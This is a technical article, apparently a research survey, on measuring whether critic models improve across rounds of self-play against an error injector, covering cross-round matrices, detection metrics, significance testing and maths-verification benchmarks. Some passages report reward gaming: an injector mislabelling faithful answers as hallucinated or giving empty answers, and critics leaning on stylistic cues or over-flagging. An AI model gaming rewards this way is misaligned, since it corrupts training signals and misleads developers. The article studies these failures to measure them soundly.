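# Measuring whether a critic model improves across rounds of self-play against an error injector

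## The training game, and why its own win rate does not show progress

Adversarial self-play is a way to train a language model to find mistakes. One model, the injector, starts from correct work, such as a solved maths problem or a working program, and puts an error into it. Another model, the critic, reads a piece of work and judges whether it contains an error. Developers use the results to update one or both models, then run the contest again. They hope that a better critic will force the injector to plant subtler errors, and that training on those errors will improve the critic further.

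Much of the appeal of self-play is that an injector can keep supplying labelled errors without the cost of expert annotation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, train critics that check single steps of mathematical solutions. They point out that labelling the errors of strong models takes people with relevant expertise, and that these labels may no longer fit the next generation of models. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, give a reason to update the injector as well. They train a detector of claims that a source document does not support, and they argue that claims from a fixed generator soon become too easy to detect, so the detector stops improving.

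The players have no standard names in the literature. The injector is called the sneaky prover, the sneaky generator or the bug generator. The critic is called the verifier, the detector, the discriminator or, if it scores each step of a solution, the process reward model. Related work trains a fixer, a model that repairs flawed code. Repairing a flaw is a different skill from noticing one, since a fixer typically receives code that has already failed a test.

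### One exchange in the game

In an example word problem, a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives 2 pens each to 30 pupils and their teacher. How many pens remain? A correct solution has three steps: 7 × 12 = 84 pens bought, 31 × 2 = 62 pens given out, and 84 − 62 = 22 pens left.

An injector with little training might change the first step to 7 × 12 = 74, which anyone who redoes the multiplication will catch. After more training, it might write that 30 × 2 = 60 pens go out and finish with 24 pens left. Every calculation in that version is right, but it leaves out the teacher, and a critic can find the error only by going back to the question. The critic receives the altered solution with no hint about its origin and returns a verdict. The critic wins the exchange if the verdict is "incorrect", and the injector wins if it is "correct".

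The critic must also judge unaltered solutions, for which the right verdict is "correct". Without them, it could win every exchange by rejecting every solution.

### Who earns what

Chen and colleagues give the winner of each exchange +1 and the loser −1. Their injector wins if it produces a step that is actually wrong and the critic accepts it; otherwise it loses.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) scores the injector's two kinds of failure differently. The injector earns +1 for a wrong step that the critic accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the critic catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The critic earns +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one, on correct and incorrect steps alike. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) adds a correction model that tries to repair the answer using the critic's diagnosis. A successful repair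 counts for the critic and against the injector.

Some designers do not want the injector to plant errors that the critic never finds, because the critic cannot learn from them. Yang and colleagues run the detector ten times on each planted error. The injector's reward rises as the detector succeeds less often, but drops to zero if the detector fails all ten times. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to training a fixer. The fixer attempts each bug four times, and the injector gets its full reward only when the share of successful repairs falls in an intermediate range.

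### Confirming that a planted error is an error

All of these rewards depend on knowing whether the altered work is wrong. This is easy to test for code. Choi and colleagues accept a bug as valid when the program still runs but fails at least one unit test, a small automatic check of what the program does. A similar check works for whole solutions to maths problems with known answers. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the solution's final answer with the known one.

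Single steps are harder to check, because no answer key exists for the middle of a solution. Chen and colleagues have a solver model finish the problem repeatedly from both the original step and the altered step. They count the altered step as a confirmed error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered one. In the pens example, if the solver continues from "60 pens go out" and sometimes adds the teacher back in and reaches the correct answer of 22, the slip does not count, although it is a real error. This rule gives fairly clean labels, but it excludes errors that a solver can recover from.

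Juneja and colleagues check the altered step without a language model, by comparing it with a reference solution on text similarity, the nouns and numbers it contains, and the order of its logical operations. A correct step that takes a different route from the reference could presumably fail this comparison, and the critic would then receive a correct step labeled "incorrect".

### Rounds, checkpoints and the question

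A round is one cycle in which the injector and critic play and developers update one or both. A checkpoint is the copy of a model saved at the end of a round. Papers differ widely in how long a round lasts. Juneja and colleagues switch which player they train after every five gradient updates (small adjustments to a model's weights). Chen and colleagues run two long rounds and collect about 6,400 training examples for the critic in one and 6,800 in the other. They number their checkpoints from zero, so Critic-0 is the critic before any self-play and Critic-2 is the critic after two rounds.

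A later checkpoint is not always trained from the one before it. Chen and colleagues make Critic-2 by training Critic-0 on the data from both rounds together. Kirchner and colleagues start their verifier from the same weights in every round and change only the mixture of solutions it trains on. A high round number therefore indicates how much adversarial data was used to train a critic, but not necessarily how long that model has been training.

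Suppose a project runs five rounds, and we want to know whether the round-5 critic finds more of the errors that matter than the round-1 critic does. The comparison is only meaningful if both critics face the same errors. The errors that matter are like the ones people and models make when they are trying to get the work right, and the game does not guarantee that an injector's errors resemble those.

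### A matrix of every critic against every injector

Let M(i,j) be the miss rate of critic i on flaws from injector j:

M(i,j) = 100 × (confirmed flaws from injector j that critic i accepts as correct) ÷ (confirmed flaws from injector j that critic i judges)

Three rounds produce three critics and three injectors, which gives nine such numbers. The injectors should all work on the same underlying problems, since otherwise an injector could look stronger just because its problems were harder. In training, each critic plays only the injector from its own round, so the training log contains only the diagonal entries, M(1,1), M(2,2) and M(3,3). On flawed items, a critic's in-game win rate is 100 minus its diagonal entry.

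Three invented matrices show how little that is. In matrix A both players improve.

| Matrix A (miss rate, %) | Injector 1 | Injector 2 | Injector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Critic 2 | 18 | 30 | 42 |
| Critic 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

In the column for injector 1, the flaws stay the same while the critic changes, and the miss rate falls from 30 to 18 to 10. In the row for critic 1, the critic stays the same while the injector changes, and the miss rate rises from 30 to 45 to 55. The critic's and injector's gains cancel, so the log shows 30, 30, 30, and a manager who looked only at the log might well stop the project.

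Matrix B has the same diagonal.

| Matrix B (miss rate, %) | Injector 1 | Injector 2 | Injector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Critic 2 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Critic 3 | 45 | 45 | 30 |

Each critic here is good only at catching flaws from its current injector. Critic 3 misses more of injector 1's flaws than critic 1 did, and the row average is 40 for all three critics, so there is no overall improvement across rounds. In matrix A, by contrast, the row averages fall from about 43 to 30 to 20.

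In matrix C the log looks best of all.

| Matrix C (miss rate, %) | Injector 1 | Injector 2 | Injector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Critic 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Critic 3 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The diagonal falls from 30 to 20 to 10, a threefold drop in missed errors, but the rows are identical, so the critic has not changed. The injector has become worse at hiding its errors, perhaps because its training went wrong or because it settled on one kind of error that is easy to spot. Conversely, if the injector in matrix A had improved a little faster, the diagonal would have risen even though every column still fell.

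A small piece of algebra separates the two players. The change along the diagonal from round 1 to round 2 splits like this:

M(2,2) − M(1,1) = [M(2,2) − M(1,2)] + [M(1,2) − M(1,1)]

The left bracket changes only the critic, and the right bracket changes only the injector. For matrix C the sum is (20 − 20) + (20 − 30), so the entire apparent gain of ten points comes from the change in the injector. For matrix A the sum is (30 − 45) + (45 − 30), so the critic gains 15 points and the change in the injector cancels them.

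However, matrix B gives the same sum as matrix A, so testing the old critic on the new injector's flaws cannot distinguish them. Testing the new critic on the old injector's flaws, M(2,1), can. In matrix A, the miss rate on those old flaws falls from 30 to 18. In matrix B, it rises from 30 to 45, so the new critic has become better at finding new flaws but worse at finding old ones.

This problem predates language models. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated predator and prey robots against each other. They note that a flat score can mean that neither side improves or that both do, and that a rising score can mean that the opponent got worse. Biologists use the term Red Queen dynamics when each side has to keep adapting just to hold its position. Simione and Nolfi also distinguish local progress, against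 current opponents, from historical progress, against past ones, and from global progress, which extends to opponents the player has never met. The diagonal of M is evidence only about local progress, while the cells below it are evidence about historical progress. Assessing global progress requires the cells above the diagonal and also errors that no injector in the matrix produced.

Chen and colleagues discuss four real cells. Critic-0 misses 20.6% of the confirmed errors of Sneaky-0, the injector before self-play, and 32.5% of Sneaky-1's. Critic-1 misses 13.2% of Sneaky-1's errors, so the miss rate along the diagonal falls by 7.4 points. That drop combines two larger changes. The new injector raised the old critic's miss rate by 11.9 points, and the new critic's miss rate on the new injector's errors is 19.3 points lower than the old critic's. The diagonal therefore shows less than half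 of the critic's gain on those errors. Whether the gain resembles matrix A or matrix B depends on how Critic-1 does on Sneaky-0's errors, which none of the four cells measures.

In the fourth cell, Critic-0 misses 30.3% of Sneaky-2's errors, slightly less than its miss rate for Sneaky-1. With 1,000 errors in each cell, this 2.2-point difference would be about one standard error, so it could easily be noise. The second round did not clearly make the injector better at fooling the original critic.

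Training a critic on games it mostly wins can also make it worse. Chen and colleagues generated their second round of data by playing Sneaky-1 against Critic-1, which missed only 13.2% of the injected errors. After training on this data, the critic's score on ProcessBench, a set of solution steps with human labels, fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They suspect the critic overfitted because the game had become too one-sided. They got a better critic by pairing Sneaky-1 with the older, weaker Critic-0.

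In some schemes the diagonal is even less informative, because the design fixes it in advance. Choi and colleagues reward the injector for bugs that the fixer repairs only some of the time, so successful training moves the in-game score toward that range however skilled the two players are. Kirchner and colleagues end a round of their main experiment when wrong solutions have become as convincing to the verifier as right ones. Each such round therefore ends near the same point, and the interesting quantity is how long the injector took to reach it.

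### Five ways a score can mislead

Matrix B shows pure co-adaptation, in which each model fits its current opponent without getting better on errors from other sources. Real cases are less clear-cut, and a partial matrix can miss them too. Choi and colleagues tested their fixer against a fixed injector checkpoint, and its repair rate rose during training. They also tested their injector against a fixed fixer checkpoint, and the repair rate fell, as it should if the bugs are getting harder. Both results suggested progress, but on bugs from outside the game, repair improved early and later got worse, most of all on human-written bugs. They attribute this to distribution drift, in which the injector's errors move away from those met in practice. This can happen because unit tests can establish that a program is broken, but not that anyone would plausibly break it that way. Their model is a fixer,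 so the result does not carry over directly to critics, but it does show that two models can make real progress against each other that is of no use outside the game.

Forgetting is a separate problem, and it can continue for a long time without affecting the in-game score. Simione and Nolfi describe a cycle in which one side uses strategy A, which beats the other side's strategy B. The other side switches to C, which beats A. The first side answers with D, which beats C, and the other side returns to B, which beats D. Each switch is an improvement against the current opponent, but the sequence ends where it began. An injector could likewise alternate between dropped quantities and sign errors while the critic keeps relearning what it once knew. The usual remedy is to keep old errors in the training data. Juneja and colleagues make half of the critic's examples correct steps and draw the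 other half from current and past injectors, "to prevent forgetting", and Kirchner and colleagues also mix in solutions from earlier rounds. This protects against injectors already in the archive, but not against kinds of error that no injector has tried.

A critic can also score well by recognising the injector's style. In the game of Kirchner and colleagues, a helpful prover writes mostly correct solutions and a sneaky prover mostly incorrect ones, so a verifier that can tell the two provers apart hardly needs to check the maths. To test how easy this is, they trained a very small discriminator to guess which prover wrote a solution. Its score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 in the last, which suggests that the easy cues had gone. Under a different reward for the provers, the two remained easy to tell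 apart throughout training. The shortcut is therefore available in some versions of the game but not in others, and one can't tell which from a log of verdicts.

Fresh examples from the same injector do not expose the shortcut, because they carry the same style. *TraceForge* (2026), a project on imitating a model's reasoning, reports that its critic, which was smaller than its generator, came to rely on superficial cues early in training. The critic still did well on pairs kept out of its training data, but its verdicts were of no use for improving the generator. Its task was to tell genuine reasoning from generated reasoning, not to find flaws, but a flaw-finding critic tested only on its own injector's output could have the same problem.

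A critic can also lower its miss rate by flagging more of everything. M counts only flawed items, so a critic that rejects all work has a miss rate of zero in every cell, but its false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that it calls flawed, is 100%. Chen and colleagues' results on PRM800K, a collection of solution steps with human labels, show a mild version of this. From round 0 to round 1, the share of wrong steps that the critic catches rises 11.9 points, from 74.2% to 86.1%, while the share of correct steps that it accepts falls 8.4 points, from 67.8% to 59.4%. The average of the two accuracies rises only from 71.0% to 72.8%, so most of the apparent improvement in detection is a greater readiness to say "incorrect". The miss rate in any cell of the matrix is therefore close to uninterpretable without a false-alarm rate beside it.

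The remaining problem is mislabeled errors. If the injector leaves the work correct but the referee records it as flawed, the critic is penalized for rightly accepting it, and the log counts a miss. Suppose a critic misses 20% of real flaws and accepts 90% of correct work. If one in ten items labeled flawed is actually correct, the measured miss rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 27%. If three in ten are correct, the measured miss rate rises to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 90 = 41%. The injector appears much stronger, although the critic's skill has not changed.

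Injectors do find this route, because it increases their reward. Yang and colleagues report that when their generator's reward depended only on the detector's failures, it could write faithful answers labeled "hallucinated". They therefore count a response as hallucinated only if it lacks the known correct answer or names something found in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then learned to refuse or give empty answers, which lack the correct answer without asserting anything false, so they added a penalty for that. They report that ablation tests confirm the value of these safeguards.

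How far to trust such safeguards depends on who runs them. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) warns that answer keys written by a model share the errors of the model that wrote the answers, so those errors become the training signal. It also cites evidence that when one model judge wrongly accepts an answer, judges from other model families tend to accept it too. To avoid outside supervision, Yang and colleagues run their model-based checks with the same base model they use to start the generator and the detector, which leaves the checks exposed to such shared errors. A unit test or a known final answer is safer on this point because it does not depend on a model's judgment.

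### Four instruments

Developers have four main ways to measure a critic outside its own game. They can score every checkpoint on a held-out flaw set, a fixed collection of flawed and correct items that were absent from training. They can also replace the injector's output with human-inserted flaws or with natural errors, which a person or model made while trying to do the task correctly. A tournament between checkpoints from different rounds fills in the whole cross-round matrix M, including the cells that the training log leaves out. Finally, developers can train a new injector, called a fresh attacker, from scratch against one frozen critic and measure how much training it needs to fool that critic.

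## Scoring every checkpoint on one fixed set of flaws

When the critics from every round judge the same held-out items, changes in the injector between rounds don't affect the comparison. Any change in score then comes from a change in the critic or from chance. However, several common shortcuts in building the set make the comparison depend on the injector again.

### Building the set

Developers should assemble the set of flaws before self-play begins and not change it afterwards. If they add to it during training, they will tend to add flaws that the current checkpoint has just missed. That checkpoint will then look worse than the others only because of when they collected the flaws.

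They also need to split the data by problem, keeping all items from one problem on the same side of the split. One maths problem can yield dozens of solutions, and a critic that trained on some of them may remember that 22 pens are left and reject any solution ending in 24 without checking a step. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, follow this rule with a benchmark of 200 maths proofs that shares no theorem with their training data. Public datasets can also share problems. Before training a critic on PRM800K, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, removed the training examples whose problems also occur in their test set. Chen and colleagues need the same filter because their critics start from PRM800K labels and practise on PRM800K problems.

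Each flawed item should have a correct partner that differs from it only in the flaw. For a planted error, the partner is the original. PRM800K also contains many pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution, and Chen and colleagues built 1,341 test pairs from them. Whole solutions are harder to match because their style can reveal whether they contain an error. In the grade-school part of ProcessBench, 37 of the 41 solutions by the small model Qwen2-1.5B contain an error, compared with 2 of the 23 by Qwen2.5-72B. A critic that recognised the two models' styles would do well on those solutions without checking the arithmetic.

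The flaws should come from several injectors, none of them from the run under test, because later critics in that run have trained on the kinds of flaws its injector produces. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues show how much a test's resemblance to the training data can matter. They trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter model with the same recipe, one on PRM800K's human labels and the other on proofs labelled with the help of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. On their own benchmark, built like the Lean training data, the Lean-trained critic scored 74.7% to the other's 60.3%. On ProcessBench it trailed, 74.9 to 83.0. It won on three other outside benchmarks, so familiarity doesn't fully explain its lead on the benchmark built like its training data. Still, a developer with only one of these benchmarks could have judged either critic the better one, depending on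 which benchmark they had.

A critic may also be unusually weak on errors from its own model. He, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* that DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower at detecting errors in its own reasoning than in that of similar models. If developers record the source of every item, they can report a miss rate for each injector and see whether a gain comes from only one of them.

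Finally, the labels need checking. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level maths and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who labelled proofs automatically, had a model review a sample of 99 without seeing the labels. It disagreed with the label on 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In many of these cases only the Lean code had failed, so they removed the categories where this was common. Even in the two largest categories they kept, the model judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The model may be wrong about some of these, but a human should read a sample of any automatically labelled set before anyone relies on it.

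### The metrics

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate together describe a critic's verdicts. In the formulas below, F is the false-alarm rate and H is the hit rate, which is 1 minus the miss rate. Researchers also call H recall on flawed items, and recall on correct items is 1 − F. Three common summaries combine the two:

balanced accuracy = [H + (1 − F)] ÷ 2

harmonic mean = 2 × H × (1 − F) ÷ [H + (1 − F)]

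d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Plain accuracy is a poor summary when flawed and correct items differ in number. ProcessBench has 2,221 flawed solutions and 1,179 correct ones, so a critic that rejected everything would be right on 65% of them. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, and the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and correct solutions would be zero.

The third summary, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which models the critic as giving every item a level of suspicion and flagging those above a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for correct items and another, of the same width, for flawed ones. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero for a critic that guesses, and moving the threshold does not change it. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

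An invented test with 100 flawed and 100 correct items shows why this is useful.

| Critic | Flawed items caught | Correct items flagged | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 70 | 20 | 75.0% | 74.7% | 1.37 |
| Round 2, run X | 85 | 37 | 74.0% | 72.4% | 1.37 |
| Round 2, run Y | 85 | 20 | 82.5% | 82.4% | 1.88 |

Both round-2 critics catch 15 more flaws than the round-1 critic, so recall alone would show the same improvement for both. But only the critic from run Y got better at telling flawed work from correct work. The critic from run X just lowered its threshold for flagging flaws, since its false alarms rose by 17 and its d′ did not change.

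Balanced accuracy can mislead in the other direction. A cautious critic that catches 40 flaws and raises 5 false alarms has a d′ of 1.39 and a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. If training only made it flag as often as the round-1 critic in the table, its balanced accuracy would rise 7.5 points even though it discriminated no better.

The same calculation helps explain Chen and colleagues' first-round result on PRM800K, where the critic caught more wrong steps but also accepted fewer correct ones. The harmonic mean fell from 70.8% to 70.3%, but d′ rose from 1.11 to 1.32. With its old d′ and the new false-alarm rate, the critic would have caught about 81% of wrong steps, but it caught 86.1%. If the bell-curve model holds, roughly 7 of the 12 points gained in recall came from flagging more steps and 5 from better discrimination.

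However, a few items can change d′ a lot when a rate is close to 0 or 1. On steps from DeltaBench, Chen and colleagues tested an older critic, Math-Shepherd, which caught 98.8% of wrong steps but accepted only 7.7% of correct ones. The harmonic mean of those two rates is 14.3%, yet Math-Shepherd's d′ is 0.83, higher than the 0.67 of another critic with a harmonic mean of 41.3%. Math-Shepherd missed roughly nine of about 770 wrong steps, and nine more misses would have cut its d′ to 0.56. When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, and the usual fix is to add half an item to the count and one item to the total before dividing. Publishing H and F for every checkpoint is safest, because readers can then compute whatever summary they want.

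The definition of "F1" also needs checking, because it varies between papers. Zheng and colleagues use it for the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. More commonly, F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are flawed. Precision depends on how common flaws are. The run Y critic has a precision of 81% when half the items are flawed, but only 18% when one in twenty is.

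### Right verdict, wrong error

A critic can correctly judge a solution flawed but blame the wrong step. In the pens example, the solution that forgot the teacher goes wrong in its second step, "30 × 2 = 60", but a reader may only become suspicious at the final answer of 24. A critic that blames the final subtraction reaches the correct verdict, but that step is fine. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step that introduces an error from the later step where it becomes visible. It argues that critics can confuse the two if they read forward and stop at the first suspicious step.

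ProcessBench tests whether a critic can locate an error by asking for the earliest wrong step. Explanations need a further check, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) provides one when training a critic of proofs. A second model compares the critic's analysis with an expert's findings, so the reward depends on more than a lucky guess that the proof is incorrect. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test becomes circular when the judge comes from the same model family that supplied the training reward.

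Results from software security suggest that models can be right about whether code is flawed far more often than they correctly identify the flaw. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 64 pairs of functions, each with one version containing a memory bug and one with the bug repaired. The models correctly judged whether a function was vulnerable 46–60% of the time, but named the actual type of bug in only 3–16% of vulnerable functions. In a larger experiment, an automated audit found errors in the models' reasoning about as often when their verdicts were correct as when they were wrong.

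Hu and colleagues then tested the auditors with planted errors. They had models write their reasoning as a structured record of memory operations, execution paths and conclusions. They altered these records in 13 ways, such as reversing two operations or flipping the verdict, each meant to introduce one of eight kinds of reasoning failure. A judge scored a hit if it flagged the planted kind of failure, and a false alarm if it flagged that kind in a record altered in some other way. Errors already present in a record did not count.

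The results show why both recall and the false-alarm rate matter. On records about memory leaks, Mistral Large caught every planted reference to a nonexistent path, with 26% false alarms, while GPT-4.1 caught 72% with 3%. Hu and colleagues attribute Mistral's high recall to over-flagging. Mistral does seem to have used a lower threshold, but it also seems to have discriminated better, since with 26% false alarms, any recall above about 97% gives a higher d′ than GPT-4.1's.

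Their auditor, which relies mostly on fixed rules, caught all of these errors with no false alarms. This result is less impressive because one rule checks for references to undeclared paths, which is exactly what one alteration inserts. To test whether their categories match real mistakes, they asked three models to list errors freely in 3,000 unaltered records, and all but 21 of the 41,365 reported errors fitted a category. This supports the categories, but it does not show that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones in the same category.

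### How large a gain has to be

A score on a finite set has a standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar items. For accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]. At 77% on 2,000 items, it is 0.94 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.3 points.

Chen and colleagues' critic went from 76.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench in its second round. This 0.9-point gain is smaller than one standard error on 2,000 items, so it is not evidence of improvement. They report a test size of 3,400 steps, which lowers the standard error only to about 1.0 point. Each critic would have to judge about 17,500 items for a 0.9-point gain to equal two standard errors.

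This calculation treats the two critics as if they had judged different random samples. They judged the same items, and a paired test uses that. McNemar's test ignores every item on which both critics are right or both are wrong. If b is the number of items that only the new critic gets right, and c the number that only the old one gets right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. On 2,000 items, a gain of 0.9 points means that b exceeds c by 18. If the critics disagree on 300 items, split 159 to 141, the statistic is 1.08 and the gain could easily be chance. If they disagree on only 60, split 39 to 21, it is 5.4, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Total scores can't distinguish these cases, so developers should save every checkpoint's verdict on every item. Several items from one problem are not independent evidence either,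 and in that case the analysis should resample whole problems.

A paired test compares only two particular checkpoints, so even a significant result doesn't show whether another round of self-play would help if someone repeated the whole procedure. Training depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples. Five complete runs with different random seeds might change the score in round 2 by +0.9, −0.6, +1.8, −1.1 and +1.5 points. A developer who had run only the third seed would have reported a clear success, but the mean gain across all five is 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.6.

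Published error bars often cover less than readers assume. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report 74.7 ± 1.8 for their critic, but the 1.8 is the spread over three evaluations of the same trained model. With 200 proofs, the choice of proofs alone adds a standard error of about 3 points, and the variation between training runs is unknown. Their 14.4-point lead over the PRM800K critic is larger than the choice of proofs could explain, but a 2-point difference between rounds would not be.

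### The human-annotated sets

Four collections with human labels are useful for critics of mathematical reasoning. All of them contain natural errors made by models.

| Set | Size | Source of the work | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | About 800,000 labelled steps | One model family, competition problems | 75.8% balanced accuracy on 1,341 pairs (Chen and colleagues, 2025) |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | 12 open models, from school to olympiad level | F1 87.9 (o1-mini, 2024); 78.3 (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reported in 2025); 84.9 (Claude Sonnet 5, 2026) |
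| DeltaBench | 1,236 long solutions, 562 of them in maths | Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ | F1 40.8 (GPT-4-turbo-128k, 2025) |
| Hard2Verify | 200 proofs for 80 problems | Frontier models, olympiad and Putnam problems | 86.0% balanced accuracy (Claude Fable 5.1, 2026) |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tasks and metrics differ. PRM800K is mainly a training set, and Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in its test data on which a critic could look for the first error. Chen and colleagues test single steps on all three of their sets because, in practice, a critic can reject a wrong step and have it redone before the solution is finished.

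For DeltaBench, He and colleagues collected solutions that average about 4,400 tokens (word fragments) and had graduates with master's and doctoral degrees label them section by section. They first used automatic checks to select solutions likely to contain errors, so DeltaBench has a higher share of flawed solutions than a user would see. Critic models tested on DeltaBench must find every flawed section, not just the first, which partly explains their low scores.

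*Hard2Verify* (2025) took over 500 hours of human labour to produce. Its problems are recent and open-ended, and a proof step must be both true and adequately justified to count as correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes the set's composition and uses its step labels to measure precision and recall. The 2026 scores in the table come from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who gave four commercial models the same instructions.

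### Where a fixed set fails

ProcessBench may be close to saturation for the strongest models, meaning that better critics no longer get better scores. The three Claude models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested scored between 84.5 and 84.9 on it, but between 81.0 and 86.0 on Hard2Verify. All three scored below the 87.9 that o1-mini achieved on ProcessBench in 2024. This suggests that something other than skill now limits the score, though it doesn't show that models got worse, because the prompts differed. A small critic at 77% still has room to improve on ProcessBench.

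Label errors set one such limit. If a share e of labels is wrong, a perfect critic scores 1 − e, and the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by 1 − 2e, provided the critic's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. With 10% wrong labels, a critic that improves from 80% to 90% appears to go from 74% to 82%. On the 200 proofs of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, all four commercial models disagreed with the labels on the same 26. Some of these proofs may be hard to judge, but if all 26 labels were wrong, a critic that judged every proof correctly would score 87%.

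Converting a dataset to a new format can add label errors. Chen and colleagues describe their ProcessBench test as 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps, with each correct step drawn from a correct solution. But the experts found only 1,179 fully correct solutions. Another 521 reach the correct final answer despite an error along the way, which brings the total to 1,700. If Chen and colleagues sorted by final answer, some of their "correct" steps may be wrong. Those errors would probably not favour one round over another, but they would lower the highest score an accurate critic could get in any round.

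Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, distorts comparisons between rounds less if it happens before self-play, because every checkpoint then starts with the same advantage. If test items enter during self-play, later critics have seen more of them and improve on the test for that reason alone. Developers who take practice problems from public collections should check them against the test set before every round.

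The test set also leaks, more subtly, when developers use it to make choices. If five checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.94 points, the highest score will exceed the true level by about 1.1 points on average. Chen and colleagues compared training strategies on ProcessBench and also reported their main result on it, so the winning strategy's score is probably a little too high. Developers can avoid this bias by using a separate development set to choose checkpoints, strategies and prompts.

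Thresholds need the same treatment. Some critics give each step a numerical score, so the evaluator must choose which scores count as "incorrect". Zheng et al. chose the cutoff that gave certain critics the highest F1 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chose both the cutoff and the scoring method that way. Both papers then included that part in the average they reported. He et al. instead flag every section that scores more than one standard deviation below the critic's mean. This avoids tuning on labels, but it cancels any overall shift in a critic's scores, so it can hide a rise in false alarms that users would notice.

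Sampling several verdicts per item also moves the threshold. *AdvancedMathBench* accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it, which catches more flaws than a single pass but also rejects more good proofs. Every checkpoint must therefore get the same number of passes.

A fixed set contains only the kinds of error its builders collected, which is its most important limit for self-play. If an injector learns in round 4 to apply theorems whose conditions do not hold, a set full of arithmetic slips can't show whether the round-5 critic learned to catch this. Old sets can be badly out of date. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same error-finding task in *Hard2Verify*, where the proofs come from newer models and harder problems. Developers can collect new kinds of flaw in a second, dated set and score all the old checkpoints on it. The original set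 should stay unchanged, because adding items would make new scores incomparable with earlier ones.

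## Round-by-round results for critics of mathematical reasoning

Chen and colleagues tested their Self-Play Critic (SPC) on three human-labelled sets before self-play, after one round and after two. Its average score rose after each round on every set, but on one set it ended up catching fewer errors. Nearly all of the clear improvement came in the first round, against an injector that had not yet had any adversarial training.

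### How SPC trains its two players

Both players start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. Chen and colleagues first trained the injector on 13,000 examples built from PRM800K. For each example, GPT-4 was given a right step and a wrong step for the same point in a solution, picked one of five error types, such as a calculation error or a misread condition, and wrote out how to get from the right step to the wrong one. For the critic, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote long critiques of PRM800K steps, and GPT-4 condensed them. Chen and colleagues kept the 21,800 critiques whose verdicts agreed with the human labels.

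Self-play itself needs no human labels for steps, but the critic has already learned from such labels in a supervised stage before self-play begins. This stage added more to the scores than self-play did. It raised the model's ProcessBench score by 8 points, from 62.8% to 70.8%, and two rounds of self-play then added 6.9 points. On PRM800K, the supervised stage added 18.2 points and self-play added 4.8.

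In each round, three solver models write solutions to problems from PRM800K's training set. About 90% of the data comes from problems that a solver gets right in one or two of four attempts. The injector rewrites one step of a correct solution, and the altered step counts as an error only if the solver never recovers from it. In round 1, the critic wrote four critiques of each confirmed error, and a right and a wrong critique of the same step made a training pair. The pairs seem to help, since the round-1 critic scored 76.8% on ProcessBench when trained with them and 75.0% without them.

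The updates use offline reinforcement learning, which means that Chen and colleagues collect a full batch of games before they change either model. Training then makes each critique or altered step more or less likely, depending on its advantage:

advantage = R − b − β × KL

R is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and b is the average reward in the batch. KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of that penalty. Half of the critic's examples are wins, so b is zero and wins and losses count equally. The injector's data contains equal numbers of steps that fooled the critic, real errors that the critic caught, and steps that did not stop the solver. Only fooling the critic is a win, so b is −1/3. Before the KL penalty, the advantage is +4/3 for a win and −2/3 for either kind of loss. The injector can therefore increase its reward by hiding its errors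 better or by producing real errors more often.

### Errors caught and false alarms

All figures in this table are percentages except d′, which follows from the two rates above it.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
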